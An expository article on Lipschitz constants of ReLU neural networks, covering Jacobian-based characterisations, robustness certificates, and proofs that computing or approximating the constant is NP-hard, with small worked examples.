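# Lipschitz constants of neural networks: why exact computation is intractable, and how weighted norms and averaged activations tighten global upper bounds

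## What a Lipschitz constant is and what it guarantees

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which the function can magnify the difference between two inputs. If the constant is 3, then moving the input by a distance of 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.3, wherever the input started. The constant is named after Rudolf Lipschitz, a mathematics professor at Bonn. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), he first wrote down an inequality of this kind in an 1864 study of Fourier series, and about a decade later he used it to say when a differential equation has only one solution.

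A neural network is also a function. An image classifier, for example, takes in a list of pixel values and returns a list of scores, one for each class. People study the Lipschitz constants of networks mostly because of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the network's answer. If the constant is small, a small alteration can change the scores only slightly, and the constant gives a checkable limit on that change. It also appears in bounds on how well a network performs on new data and in the training of some image generators, as Scaman and Virmaux (2018) note in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*. Computing the constant exactly is NP-hard (no known algorithm does it in reasonable time for every network), so in practice people use upper bounds, and the one that is easiest to compute can be much too large.

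### The network and the norms

A fully connected ReLU network alternates two operations. It multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a vector, and then it applies the ReLU function σ(t) = max(0, t) to every coordinate. With m matrices the whole network is

f(x) = Wₘ σ(Wₘ₋₁ σ( … σ(W₁x + b₁) … ) + bₘ₋₁) + bₘ.

The matrices W₁, …, Wₘ hold the weights and the vectors b₁, …, bₘ hold the biases. The network has m layers, of which m−1 are hidden, since no ReLU follows the last matrix. A 2-layer network therefore has one hidden layer. *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Pintore and Després, 2024) counts only the hidden layers, so its layer counts are lower by one. Each coordinate of a hidden layer is a neuron. A neuron is on when the input to its ReLU is positive, and the ReLU then outputs that input unchanged. Otherwise the neuron is off and outputs zero.

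A norm measures the size of a change, and three are common. The Euclidean norm is the ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates. The sum norm adds up the absolute values of the coordinates, and the maximum norm takes the largest absolute value. The vector (3, −4) has Euclidean norm 5, sum norm 7 and maximum norm 4. The right choice depends on the kind of change being considered. For example, if an attacker may change every pixel of an image by up to a fixed amount, that amount limits the maximum norm of the change.

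A matrix gets its size from what it does to vectors. Its operator norm is the largest factor by which it stretches one:

‖M‖ = the maximum of ‖Mx‖ / ‖x‖ over all x ≠ 0.

The operator norm of a matrix M depends on the norms chosen for x and for Mx. With the maximum norm on both sides, it is the largest row sum of absolute values, and with the sum norm on both sides, it is the largest column sum of absolute values. With the Euclidean norm on both sides, it is the largest singular value of the matrix, called the spectral norm. This has no such simple formula, but standard numerical routines compute it quickly. In an example from Pintore and Després, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1) has spectral norm √2, while its largest row and column sums are both 2. If the −1 becomes a 1, the spectral norm rises to 2, but the sums don't change because they ignore signs.

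### The constant, bounds on it, and regions

The Lipschitz constant L(f) is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖ for every pair of inputs x and y.

All norms from here on are Euclidean unless another is named. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) calls this smallest number the "true Lipschitz constant". The word "true" is useful because many other numbers in the literature have similar names.

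A Lipschitz bound is any number proved to be at least as large as the Lipschitz constant. If a function's constant is 3, then 3, 10 and 1,000 are all valid bounds, but smaller bounds are more informative. The best-known bound for neural networks goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013), which multiplies the operator norms of the layers. The product is a valid bound because each matrix stretches a difference between inputs by at most its norm, and ReLU never lengthens it. Trying many pairs of inputs and recording the largest magnification found gives a lower estimate of the constant. This can show how loose a bound may be, but it can't guarantee an upper limit, since an untried pair may be magnified more.

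A small upper bound on the Lipschitz constant rules out small adversarial changes, but a large one does not show that such changes exist, as Szegedy and colleagues pointed out. The bound may be large only because it is loose.

The definition above ranges over all inputs, so L(f) is the global constant. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, study the local constant, which requires x and y to lie in a stated region. The local constant never exceeds the global one and can be far smaller. For example, the function x² has a constant of 2 over inputs between −1 and 1, but no finite global constant, because its slope grows without bound. ReLU networks always have a finite global constant, as shown next.

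### Why the constant is the largest Jacobian norm

For a function with one input and one output, the Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope. With several inputs and outputs the Jacobian takes the place of the slope. It is the matrix J(x) of partial derivatives, and for a tiny step h the output changes by J(x)h, up to an error much smaller than h. A ReLU network has kinks, where neurons switch on or off and no Jacobian exists, but Rademacher's theorem disposes of most of the worry: a Lipschitz function has a Jacobian everywhere except on a set of zero volume. Scaman and Virmaux start from this theorem and the formula that goes with it,

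L(f) = the supremum of ‖J(x)‖ over all x at which the Jacobian exists.

L(f) cannot be smaller than the supremum of ‖J(x)‖. At any point x with a Jacobian, a tiny step in the direction that J(x) stretches most moves the output by almost exactly ‖J(x)‖ times the length of the step, so L(f) must be at least ‖J(x)‖.

The Lipschitz constant cannot be larger than the supremum either. Along the straight line from x to y, each small step changes the output by at most the supremum times the length of the step. The lengths add up to ‖x − y‖, so the total change is at most the supremum times ‖x − y‖. If the line runs along a kink, we can shift it sideways by an arbitrarily small amount, and the bound still holds for the original line because f is continuous.

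The second half of the argument needs the straight line to stay inside the region. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a survey by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), therefore requires the domain to be convex for the equality to hold, meaning that it contains the line between any two of its points. The global formula is safe because all of space is convex, but the equality can fail for local constants if the region is not. For example, the function σ(x) − σ(x − 1) is 0 for negative x, rises to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and stays there. If the region consists of the inputs between −1 and 0 and those between 1 and 2, every slope is zero. Yet two points just either side of the gap are about 1 apart and have outputs that differ by 1, so the local constant is 1. Jordan and Dimakis state the equality for any open region, which is too broad, but the regions on which they compute surround a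 single polytope, where this problem does not arise.

For a ReLU network the Jacobian has an explicit form. A neuron that is on multiplies its input by 1 and a neuron that is off multiplies it by 0, so the chain rule gives

J(x) = Wₘ Dₘ₋₁ Wₘ₋₁ … D₁ W₁,

where each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. Only the D matrices depend on x, and they depend on it only through the activation pattern, the list of which neurons are on and which are off. All inputs that share a pattern share a Jacobian. Within the region they occupy, the network is simply a linear map plus a constant.

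This turns a search over infinitely many inputs into a search over a finite list. A network with N hidden neurons has at most 2ᴺ activation patterns, each with one matrix, and the Lipschitz constant is the largest norm among the matrices whose patterns occur. The constant is therefore finite. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) uses this form of the constant to prove its Lipschitz bound. However, with 100 hidden neurons, the list may have about 10³⁰ entries. Some patterns are also impossible because the conditions they place on x contradict one another, and their matrices must be excluded when computing the true constant.

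At a kink, Jordan and Dimakis use the generalized Jacobian, which consists of the limits of nearby Jacobians together with all their weighted averages. An average of matrices never has a larger norm than the largest of them, so kinks don't increase the supremum. Automatic differentiation, however, can return a wrong slope at a kink. For example, the function 2x − σ(x) + σ(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere. PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks, takes the slope of ReLU at zero to be 0 and so returns a slope of 2 for this function at x = 0. A search for the largest gradient that included this point would give a constant twice the true value. Jordan and Dimakis prove that such errors can occur only for special parameter values, which make up a set of zero volume among all choices of weights and biases for a ReLU network.

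### Three small networks

The table uses three 2-layer networks, each with two hidden neurons and no biases, so that every calculation fits on one line. A semicolon starts a new matrix row, and diag(4, 1) is the matrix with 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

| Network | W₁ | W₂ | Function | Jacobians that occur | True constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | diag(4, 1) | [1 4] | 4σ(x₁) + 4σ(x₂) | [4 4], [4 0], [0 4], [0 0] | 4√2 ≈ 5.66 |
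| B | [1; −1] | [1 1] | absolute value of x | 1 and −1 | 1 |
| C | [1; −1] | [1 −1] | x | 1 | 1 |

Network A has two inputs. Its first neuron is on when x₁ is positive and its second when x₂ is positive, so all four on/off patterns occur. With both neurons on, the Jacobian is W₂W₁ = [4 4], whose Euclidean norm is √(16 + 16) = 4√2. The Jacobians for the other three patterns have norms 4, 4 and 0. The true Lipschitz constant is the largest of these norms, 4√2. If the input were measured in the maximum norm, the constant would be 8, because both coordinates can then change by the full amount at once. In the sum norm, it would be 4.

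Networks B and C have one input and differ in a single sign. In both, the first neuron receives x and the second receives −x. The first is on only for positive x and the second only for negative x, so they are never on together. Network B has slope 1 for positive x and −1 for negative x, so it computes the absolute value of x. Network C has slope 1 in both cases, so it computes x itself. Both networks have a true Lipschitz constant of 1.

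Applying the formula to the impossible pattern, with both neurons on, gives 1 − 1 = 0 for network B and 1 + 1 = 2 for network C. A calculation that included this pattern would return the right constant for B but twice the right constant for C.

Biases can change the true Lipschitz constant even though they leave the weight matrices alone. A bias does not affect how much its own layer stretches a difference, but it moves the points at which neurons switch. Adding 1 to the input of each hidden neuron in network C, for example, turns the function into σ(x + 1) − σ(1 − x). For x between −1 and 1, both neurons are now on and the slope is 2, so the true constant has doubled.

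### From the constant to a certificate

A classifier picks the class with the highest score. Its Lipschitz constant describes the map from inputs to scores. The map from inputs to labels can't be Lipschitz if the classifier ever changes its answer, because the label jumps at the boundary between two classes. Some networks end in a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities without changing their order. For these networks, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) recommend in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* using the scores before the softmax.

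Suppose that at input x the top score leads the runner-up by a margin g, and that L is a Lipschitz bound for the whole vector of scores. Change the input by δ. The score vector then moves by some vector Δ whose length is at most L‖δ‖. For a rival class to draw level, the top score must fall and the rival's must rise by amounts that together make up at least g. The shortest movement that achieves this splits the work equally, with g/2 from each, and has length √(g²/4 + g²/4) = g/√2. Any other split is longer. If L‖δ‖ is less than g/√2, then no rival can catch up, and hence the answer stays the same for every perturbation with

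‖δ‖ < g / (√2 L).

The right-hand side is a certified radius, and the inequality is the margin certificate. Tsuzuku et al. prove this Euclidean form, and Luo et al. and Brau et al. give versions for other norms, in which only the factor √2 changes. The factor is 2 if the inputs and the scores both use the maximum norm, because the top score can fall by the full amount the bound allows while a rival rises by the same amount. It is 1 if both use the sum norm.

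For example, suppose the two highest scores are 7 and 4, so that g = 3, and the true Lipschitz constant is L = 5. The certified radius is then 3/(5√2) ≈ 0.42. If the best available bound on L is 15, the certified radius drops to 0.14, even though the network is just as robust. Tight bounds matter in practice because overestimating L by some factor shrinks the certified radius by the same factor, for every input.

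The factor √2 can be wasteful because it allows for the worst pair of scores. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) describes an alternative that gives each rival class its own Lipschitz constant, which bounds how fast the difference between the top score and that rival's score can change. Tsuzuku and colleagues have a simple version. Let w_c and w_j be the rows of the last weight matrix for the top class and for rival j. The difference between their scores then changes at a rate of at most ‖w_c − w_j‖ times the bound for the rest of the network. Since ‖w_c − w_j‖ is never more than √2 times the norm of the whole last matrix, the result is never worse than applying the general formula with that norm times the bound for the rest as the Lipschitz constant. It is better when the two rows are similar.

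When a classifier compares a single score with a threshold, there is no competing score, so the factor of √2 doesn't appear. To reach the threshold, the score must change by the gap between its current value and the threshold, so the certified radius is that gap divided by L. For network A with threshold 1, the input (1, 1) scores 8, so the gap is 7 and the radius is 7/(4√2) ≈ 1.24. No larger radius could be certified, because the input (0.125, 0.125) lies at that distance and scores exactly 1. A bound of 12√2, three times the true constant, would certify a radius of only 0.41.

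Even the exact global constant can certify a radius smaller than the true distance to the threshold. At the input (1, −1) the same network has score 4, which is 3 above the threshold, so the global constant certifies a radius of 3/(4√2) ≈ 0.53. The nearest input that scores 1 is (0.25, −1), at distance 0.75. The certified radius is smaller because the global constant comes from the Jacobian [4 4], which applies in a different part of the input space, while the second neuron is off at (1, −1). Over the inputs with negative x₂ the local constant is 4, which gives 3/4 = 0.75, the exact distance. A local constant only covers perturbations that stay inside its region, so one has to check that the ball of radius 0.75 around the input fits. It does, because x₂ never rises above −0.25 in that ball. The local constant may need recomputing for each new input, whereas a global bound is computed once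 and each certificate then takes a single evaluation of the network.

A certificate proves that a network's answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong. Brau and colleagues point out that a network that is confidently wrong at x stays wrong throughout the certified neighbourhood. They add that a sharper value of L cannot make a network robust if training left the boundary between classes close to the data. No method can certify a radius larger than the distance to that boundary, and a better bound can only bring the certified radius closer to that distance.

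Certified radii can be too small because the computed bound is loose, or because relying on a Lipschitz constant is itself conservative. In 2018, Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated both effects for an image classifier trained without any control on its Lipschitz constant, and the loose bound accounted for nearly all of the shortfall. By their estimate, replacing the bound with the true global constant would have enlarged the certified radii about 40 times. Using local constants instead of the global one would have enlarged them by another 13 percent, and the smallest adversarial changes they could find were 1.8 times larger still. The factor of 40 may be somewhat exaggerated, because they estimated the true constants from the largest gradients found in a search, which can only be too low. In a second network, which they had trained to have large margins relative to its bound, the corresponding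 factor was 1.42.

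## Why computing the exact constant is NP-hard

A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly check a proof of "yes". "Fast" means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem.

In 2018 Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is NP-hard, even if the network has only one hidden layer. They posed the problem as a yes-or-no question: given two weight matrices and a number ℓ, is L(f) at most ℓ? Computing L(f) is at least as hard as answering this question, because anyone who knew L(f) could simply compare it with ℓ. The difficulty lies in deciding which neurons should be on.

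### The longest subset sum

Take a 2-layer network with one output, no biases, and output weights that all equal 1:

f(x) = σ(a₁·x) + σ(a₂·x) + … + σ(aₙ·x).

The vectors a₁, …, aₙ are the rows of the first weight matrix. If aₖ·x is positive, neuron k is on and adds aₖ·x, whose gradient is aₖ, to the output. Otherwise it adds nothing. The gradient of f at x is therefore the sum of the vectors aₖ whose neurons are on, and the Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest sum that an input can produce.

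For these networks we can ignore the question of which sums an input produces, because the longest one always occurs. Let v be the longest sum that any subset of the vectors gives, and feed v itself to the network. Suppose a vector aₖ in the subset had aₖ·v ≤ 0. Taking it out would change the squared length from ‖v‖² to ‖v‖² − 2aₖ·v + ‖aₖ‖², which is larger, so v would not have been the longest sum. In the same way, a vector outside the subset with aₖ·v ≥ 0 would make the sum longer if we added it. (Vectors equal to zero make no difference and can be dropped.) So at the input v exactly the chosen neurons are on, the gradient is v, and

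L(f) = the maximum of ‖sum of the aₖ in S‖ over all subsets S.

In *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026) give a different proof of the same equality, also without any condition on the vectors.

For example, let a₁ = (3, 0), a₂ = (−1, 2) and a₃ = (−1, −2). There are eight subsets:

| Neurons on | Sum | Length | Does some input produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
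| none | (0, 0) | 0 | no |
| 1 | (3, 0) | 3 | yes |
| 2 | (−1, 2) | √5 ≈ 2.24 | yes |
| 3 | (−1, −2) | √5 ≈ 2.24 | yes |
| 1 and 2 | (2, 2) | √8 ≈ 2.83 | yes |
| 1 and 3 | (2, −2) | √8 ≈ 2.83 | yes |
| 2 and 3 | (−2, 0) | 2 | yes |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (1, 0) | 1 | no |

The longest sum has length 3, so the Lipschitz constant is 3. The network reaches it where only the first neuron is on. Turning on all three neurons would give a sum of length 1, because a₂ and a₃ partly cancel a₁ and cancel each other in the second coordinate. No input turns on all three, because a₂·x and a₃·x add up to −2x₁ and so can't both be positive when x₁ is positive.

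Trying every subset is easy with three vectors, but each additional neuron doubles the number of subsets. Having many candidates does not by itself make a problem hard. For example, a navigation system quickly finds the shortest route between two cities, even though there are astronomically many routes. To show that the subset problem has no similarly fast method, one has to connect it to problems already known to be hard.

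### The reduction

Scaman and Virmaux start from a known NP-hard problem, maximizing a convex quadratic function over a hypercube:

maximize (h₁·s)² + (h₂·s)² + … + (h_d·s)², where every coordinate of s lies between 0 and 1.

The vectors h₁, …, h_d are given, and s is the unknown. The same function can be written as sᵀHs, where H is the sum of the matrices hᵢhᵢᵀ. The proof assumes that H has full rank.

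These vectors define a network with d inputs and one hidden neuron for each coordinate of s. The first weight matrix, M₁, has columns h₁, …, h_d. The second, M₂, is a row of ones (the paper adds rows of zeros, which change nothing). This network has the form described above, with the rows of M₁ as the vectors aₖ.

Now treat s as a list of switches, with sₖ = 1 if neuron k is on and 0 if it is off. The Jacobian for that pattern is

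M₂ diag(s) M₁ = (h₁·s, h₂·s, …, h_d·s).

Its squared norm is the function to be maximized. The paper omits a square root when it equates the norm itself with this sum of squares, but the next line of the proof uses the squared norm, and the argument is sound.

Two gaps remain. The first is that the Lipschitz constant depends only on patterns that some input produces, while the quadratic problem allows every s. If H has full rank, some input produces every pattern, because the rows of M₁ are then linearly independent and M₁x takes every possible value as x varies. For any given pattern, there is therefore an x for which M₁x is 1 for each neuron that should be on and −1 for each that should be off.

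The other gap is that the quadratic problem allows fractional values such as sₖ = 0.4, whereas a ReLU has slope 0 or 1. This does not change the maximum, because the function is convex. When every coordinate of s except sₖ is fixed, the function is a straight line or an upward-opening parabola in sₖ, so it reaches its maximum between 0 and 1 at one of the two ends. Moving sₖ to that end never lowers the value. Repeating this for each coordinate in turn gives a corner of the hypercube, where every entry is 0 or 1.

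The maximum of the quadratic function therefore equals L(f)². Writing down the two matrices takes almost no time, so a fast algorithm for computing the Lipschitz constant would also solve the quadratic problem quickly.

In the three-vector example, the columns of M₁ are h₁ = (3, −1, −1) and h₂ = (0, 2, −2), and the function is (3s₁ − s₂ − s₃)² + (2s₂ − 2s₃)². It equals 9 at the corner (1, 0, 0), 1 at (1, 1, 1) and ¼ at the centre of the cube. Two of the eight patterns never occur because H is a 3 × 3 matrix of rank 2 and so fails the full-rank condition. The answer is still right because the pattern with the longest sum always occurs.

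The quadratic problem includes Max-Cut, a well-known NP-hard problem, as a special case. Max-Cut is the problem of splitting the points of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. Give each point k a switch sₖ, equal to 0 or 1 depending on its group. For each edge, take a vector h with 1 at one endpoint, −1 at the other and 0 elsewhere. Then h·s is 0 if both endpoints are in the same group and ±1 otherwise, so the sum of (h·s)² over all edges is the number of edges between the groups. The corresponding network has one neuron per point and one input per edge, and its squared Lipschitz constant is the size of the largest cut. For a triangle, the best split cuts two of the three edges, so the constant is √2.

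H does not have full rank in this construction, since turning on every neuron gives a sum of zero. Giving each neuron its own extra input with a small weight makes H full rank. If the weights are small enough, the squared constant rises by less than 1, so rounding it down still gives the size of the cut.

### The longest vector in a zonotope

The subset problem also has a geometric form. For each vector aₖ, draw the line segment from the origin to aₖ. Pick one point from each segment and add the points up. The set of all sums that can arise in this way is a zonotope:

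Z = { λ₁a₁ + … + λₙaₙ : every λₖ lies between 0 and 1 }.

For the three vectors above, Z is a hexagon with corners (3, 0), (2, 2), (−1, 2), (−2, 0), (−1, −2) and (2, −2). These are the six sums that some input produces, and the other two, (0, 0) and (1, 0), lie inside the hexagon. *Parameterized Complexity of $L_p$-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (Das, Froese and colleagues, 2026) explains why this always happens: each corner of the zonotope corresponds to one region of inputs on which the network is linear, and equals the gradient there.

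The correspondence holds because σ(aₖ·x) is the maximum of λₖaₖ·x over λₖ between 0 and 1. Adding these maxima shows that f(x) is the maximum of z·x over all z in Z, which is reached at the corner farthest in the direction of x. The Lipschitz constant is the distance from the origin to the farthest point of Z, which is always a corner because length is a convex function. In the example, that corner is (3, 0).

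This form of the hardness result predates the work on neural networks. Bodlaender and co-authors proved in 1990 that finding the longest vector in a zonotope is NP-hard, as Das and colleagues recount. Other researchers studied the same problem under the name Longest Vector Sum, with uses in clustering and signal processing, before anyone connected it to networks with positive output weights.

Such networks are convex functions of their input, and there are fast algorithms for finding the minimum of a convex ReLU network. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana stress that convexity does not help with finding the steepest slope.

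If some output weights are negative, describing the gradients takes two zonotopes. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) write the network as f⁺ − f⁻, where f⁺ collects the neurons with positive output weights and f⁻ those with negative ones. Each part has its own zonotope, and the gradient at x is the first zonotope's farthest corner in the direction of x minus the second's. In network C the zonotopes are the intervals from 0 to 1 and from −1 to 0. A positive x picks the corners 1 and 0, and a negative x picks 0 and −1, so the slope is 1 either way. The impossible pattern with slope 2 would pair 1 with −1, but no x picks both. With mixed signs, the longest sum may therefore come from an impossible pattern, so an exact algorithm has to check which patterns occur.

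### Why a search for the largest gradient falls short

A large Lipschitz constant is easy to prove once someone has found the right neurons. In the three-vector example, naming the first neuron and measuring its vector proves that the constant is at least 3. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana use this to show that deciding whether the constant is at least ℓ is NP-complete, meaning both NP-hard and in NP, for networks with all output weights equal to 1. A robustness certificate instead needs a proof that no subset gives a longer sum. No one knows a type of short proof for this that works for every network, and most complexity theorists think none exists.

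Searching for inputs with large Jacobians therefore gives only lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant, as does trying pairs of inputs, and using a lower bound in a certificate is unsafe. Suppose a search on network A ends at (1, −1), where the Jacobian [4 0] has norm 4, and we use 4 as the Lipschitz constant instead of 4√2. With threshold 1, the certified radius at (1, 1) would rise from 1.24 to 7/4 = 1.75, although the nearest input that reaches the threshold is 1.24 away.

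Gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves x a small step in the direction that increases ‖J(x)‖ fastest, fails at the first step for ReLU networks. Inputs with the same activation pattern share a Jacobian, so ‖J(x)‖ is piecewise constant and its gradient is zero wherever it exists. At (1, −1) in network A, every small step leaves the norm at 4, even though the norm is larger where x₂ is positive. Smooth activations provide a gradient to follow, but the search can still stop at a local maximum.

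Scaman and Virmaux tried simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse point to escape a local maximum. They tested it on networks with two inputs and 20 neurons per hidden layer, small enough to check with a fine grid. For a 10-layer network, the grid search found a Jacobian norm of 17.1, while annealing reached only 5.77. Even evaluating the norm at the data points gave a better lower bound than annealing, 10.04. A grid is practical only for a handful of inputs, because ten inputs with 100 values each need 10²⁰ points.

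Another option is to run gradient ascent on the switches s instead of on x, letting the switches take fractional values. The norm then varies smoothly, but the search can still get stuck. For example, a network with one input and the vectors 3, −2 and −2 has slope 3 for positive x and −4 for negative x, so its constant is 4. At s = (1, 0, 0), the norm |3s₁ − 2s₂ − 2s₃| is 3, and any small change to a switch lowers it. A search that reaches this point stops there, even though s = (0, 1, 1) gives 4.

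In practice this kind of ascent can do much better than the example suggests. Scaman and Virmaux use it in one of their bounds when a hidden layer is too wide to try every pattern. They report an error of at most 1 percent whenever they could compute the exact optimum, which was only for layers of up to about 20 neurons. The error on wider layers is unknown, and if the ascent falls short of the optimum, the result may not be a valid upper bound.

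### What the theorem leaves open

NP-hardness is a worst-case result. Unless P = NP, meaning that every problem in NP has a fast algorithm, no algorithm can compute the exact constant quickly for every network, but many networks may still be easy. The proof uses networks whose weights are chosen to encode another problem, and the theorem does not show how often training produces such weights.

The problem is easy when no two of the vectors aₖ have a negative dot product. Adding a vector then never shortens a sum, so the longest sum is the sum of all of them. Network A is an example. Multiplying its output weights into the rows of W₁ gives the perpendicular vectors (4, 0) and (0, 4), whose sum has length 4√2. A single layer is also easy. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, prove that for a square matrix followed by its activation,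 the constant is the norm of the matrix, apart from exceptional cases. For ReLU, this holds when the matrix is invertible because some input then turns on every neuron. The hardness starts when a second matrix follows the ReLU, because the vectors can then cancel.

The difficulty also depends on the norm. If the sum norm measures the change in the input, the Lipschitz constant of a one-output network is the largest absolute value of any single coordinate of its gradients. For the networks in this section, each coordinate can be handled separately. Turning on the vectors whose first coordinate is positive makes the gradient's first coordinate as large as possible, and turning on the others makes it as negative as possible. In the three-vector example, this gives 3 and −2 for the first coordinate and 2 and −2 for the second, so the constant is 3. With d inputs, there are 2d sums to compute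 instead of 2ⁿ. Froese and colleagues extend this to convex ReLU networks of any depth, where each of the 2d sums becomes a linear program, an optimization problem with fast algorithms.

Restricting the inputs to a ball around the origin does not make the Euclidean problem easier. Without biases, multiplying x by a positive number leaves the activation pattern unchanged, so every pattern occurs arbitrarily close to the origin. The local constant on the ball therefore equals the global one, as Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana note for the unit ball. The problem can be much easier on a small ball around another point, because if the ball lies within a single linear region, one Jacobian gives the constant.

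An NP-hard problem may still be solvable at the sizes a given application needs. Kuang and colleagues list several exact methods for the Lipschitz constant, including mixed-integer programming, which combines continuous variables with on/off variables for the neurons, and branch-and-bound, which discards groups of on/off patterns once a bound shows that none of them can give the largest value. These methods take exponential time in the worst case, but they can finish on small networks.

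The theorem also places no limit on the number of inputs, and its proof requires at least as many inputs as hidden neurons so that H can have full rank. With only two inputs, the zonotope is a polygon with at most 2n corners, and checking them all is quick even for thousands of neurons. Finally, the theorem concerns only exact values, and the 2018 proof does not rule out a method guaranteed to come within 1 percent of the constant. Such a method would be almost as useful for certificates, although Jordan and Dimakis later showed that even approximation can be hard.

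## How hard the problem stays for approximate answers and small networks

Unless P = NP, no fast method can always come within 1 percent of the Lipschitz constant, even for 2-layer ReLU networks. The 2018 hardness proof left this question open.

For the Max-Cut network from the last section, the squared Lipschitz constant is the size of the largest cut. Johan Håstad proved that approximating the largest cut within any factor below 17/16 is NP-hard. (An algorithm approximates a quantity within a factor c if its answer is always between the true value and c times that value.) Approximating the Lipschitz constant within any factor below √(17/16), or about 1.03, is therefore NP-hard too. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (Li, Liu and You, 2026) gives this argument in detail. The paper is mainly about controllers that solve a quadratic program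 at every step, but the controller in its proof computes the same function as a 2-layer ReLU network.

### Networks that count independent sets

With one more layer, approximation becomes much harder, as Jordan and Dimakis showed in 2020 by starting from the maximum independent set problem. This problem asks for the size of the largest independent set in a graph, meaning a set of points no two of which share an edge. For a graph with n points, the answer n is always within a factor n of the truth. Complexity theorists have shown that fast algorithms can hardly improve on this, because they cannot guarantee a factor of n^0.99, or of n to any other fixed power below 1.

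Jordan and Dimakis build a 3-layer network with one input xᵢ for each point i of the graph. The first hidden layer clamps each input to the range from −1 to 1, using ψ(t) = σ(t + 1) − σ(t − 1) − 1. A value near 1 means that the point is in the set, and a value near −1 means that it is not. The second hidden layer has one neuron per point, and neuron i receives

ψ(xᵢ) − (the sum of ψ(xⱼ) over all neighbours j of i) − (dᵢ + 1 − ε),

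where dᵢ is the number of neighbours and ε is a small positive number. The ψ terms add up to at most dᵢ + 1, so the neuron is on only if xᵢ is close to 1 and the inputs of all its neighbours are close to −1. Two points that share an edge can't both have their neurons on, because each would need the other's input to be close to −1. The neurons that are on therefore always mark an independent set, and a suitable input produces any independent set we like.

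The output is a weighted sum of the neurons, where neuron i has weight 1/(dᵢ + 1). When neuron i is on, it contributes up to dᵢ + 1 entries of size 1/(dᵢ + 1) to the gradient, so their absolute values add up to at most 1, and to exactly 1 if no clamp has reached its limit. Contributions from different neurons never cancel, because coordinate i receives positive entries only when xᵢ is near 1 and negative entries only when it is near −1. So the largest possible sum of absolute values in the gradient equals the size of the largest independent set. As with network A, this largest sum is the Lipschitz constant when changes in the input are measured in the maximum norm.

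For example, in a graph of three points in a row, with edges between 1 and 2 and between 2 and 3, the largest independent set consists of the two end points. At an input just inside (1, −1, 1), neurons 1 and 3 are on and contribute (½, −½, 0) and (0, −½, ½) to the gradient, which is (½, −1, ½). The absolute values of its entries add up to 2.

For the sum norm, Jordan and Dimakis add one more input that feeds every neuron in the second hidden layer, so that the count appears in a single coordinate of the gradient. In both norms, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, no fast algorithm can guarantee an approximation factor that grows slightly more slowly than the number of inputs. Their theorem expresses the factor in terms of the length of the network's description, but a graph with many edges gives about n² weights, so the proof supports a near-linear factor only in the number of inputs.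 The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Under this hypothesis, any algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a logical formula made of three-variable clauses, needs time exponential in the number of variables.

### Why no factor can be guaranteed

Approximating the Lipschitz constant of a 3-layer network is intractable even within a factor as large as a million or 2ⁿ. Some of these networks have a Lipschitz constant of zero, and an algorithm that is correct within any factor must return 0 for them and a positive number for all others. It would therefore decide whether a network's output ever changes, which is also intractable.

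Froese and colleagues explain the hardness by starting from an NP-hard problem, deciding whether a 2-layer network g has a positive output for some input. Applying one more ReLU to the output of g gives a 3-layer network σ(g(x)), which is zero everywhere exactly when g is never positive. The networks g in the hardness proof also take negative values, so σ(g(x)) can't be a positive constant, and its Lipschitz constant is zero only if g is never positive. Any approximation algorithm for the Lipschitz constant would therefore decide whether g is ever positive. The argument works in every norm because a constant function always has Lipschitz constant zero.

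Flipping the signs of the output weights in network B and applying another ReLU gives a network that computes σ(−|x|), which is zero everywhere. Its Lipschitz constant is therefore 0, but the product of its layers' norms is √2 × √2 × 1 = 2, so the bound is off by an infinite factor. The cancellation is easy to see in a network this small, but the theorem means that no fast method can detect every such cancellation in larger ones.

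For 2-layer networks, the zero test is easy. Each neuron puts a kink in the function along the hyperplane where it switches, so the function can be zero only if neurons that share a hyperplane cancel each other's kinks. Comparing weight vectors shows which neurons share one. An argument based on the zero test therefore doesn't rule out approximating the constant of a 2-layer network within a moderate factor. Semidefinite programs can guarantee a constant factor if we also count activation patterns that no input can produce, as explained in a later section.

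### Networks with few inputs

A 2-layer network with two inputs is an easy case because a polygon has few corners, as noted in the last section. With more inputs and layers, one can still list the regions on which the network is linear. Each neuron in the first hidden layer switches along a hyperplane, and n hyperplanes divide a d-dimensional space into at most on the order of n^d regions. Inside each region, the neurons of the second hidden layer also switch along hyperplanes, which divide the region into at most on the order of n^d pieces. An m-layer network with n neurons per hidden layer therefore has at most on the order of n^((m−1)d) regions.

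Froese and colleagues describe an algorithm that builds the list of regions layer by layer. For each region, it stores the linear map and the inequalities that define the boundary. It then splits the region along the next layer's hyperplanes and uses linear programs to discard pieces with no volume. The exact constant is the largest Jacobian norm among the remaining regions. The algorithm takes n^((m−1)d) time multiplied by a polynomial in the length of the network's description.

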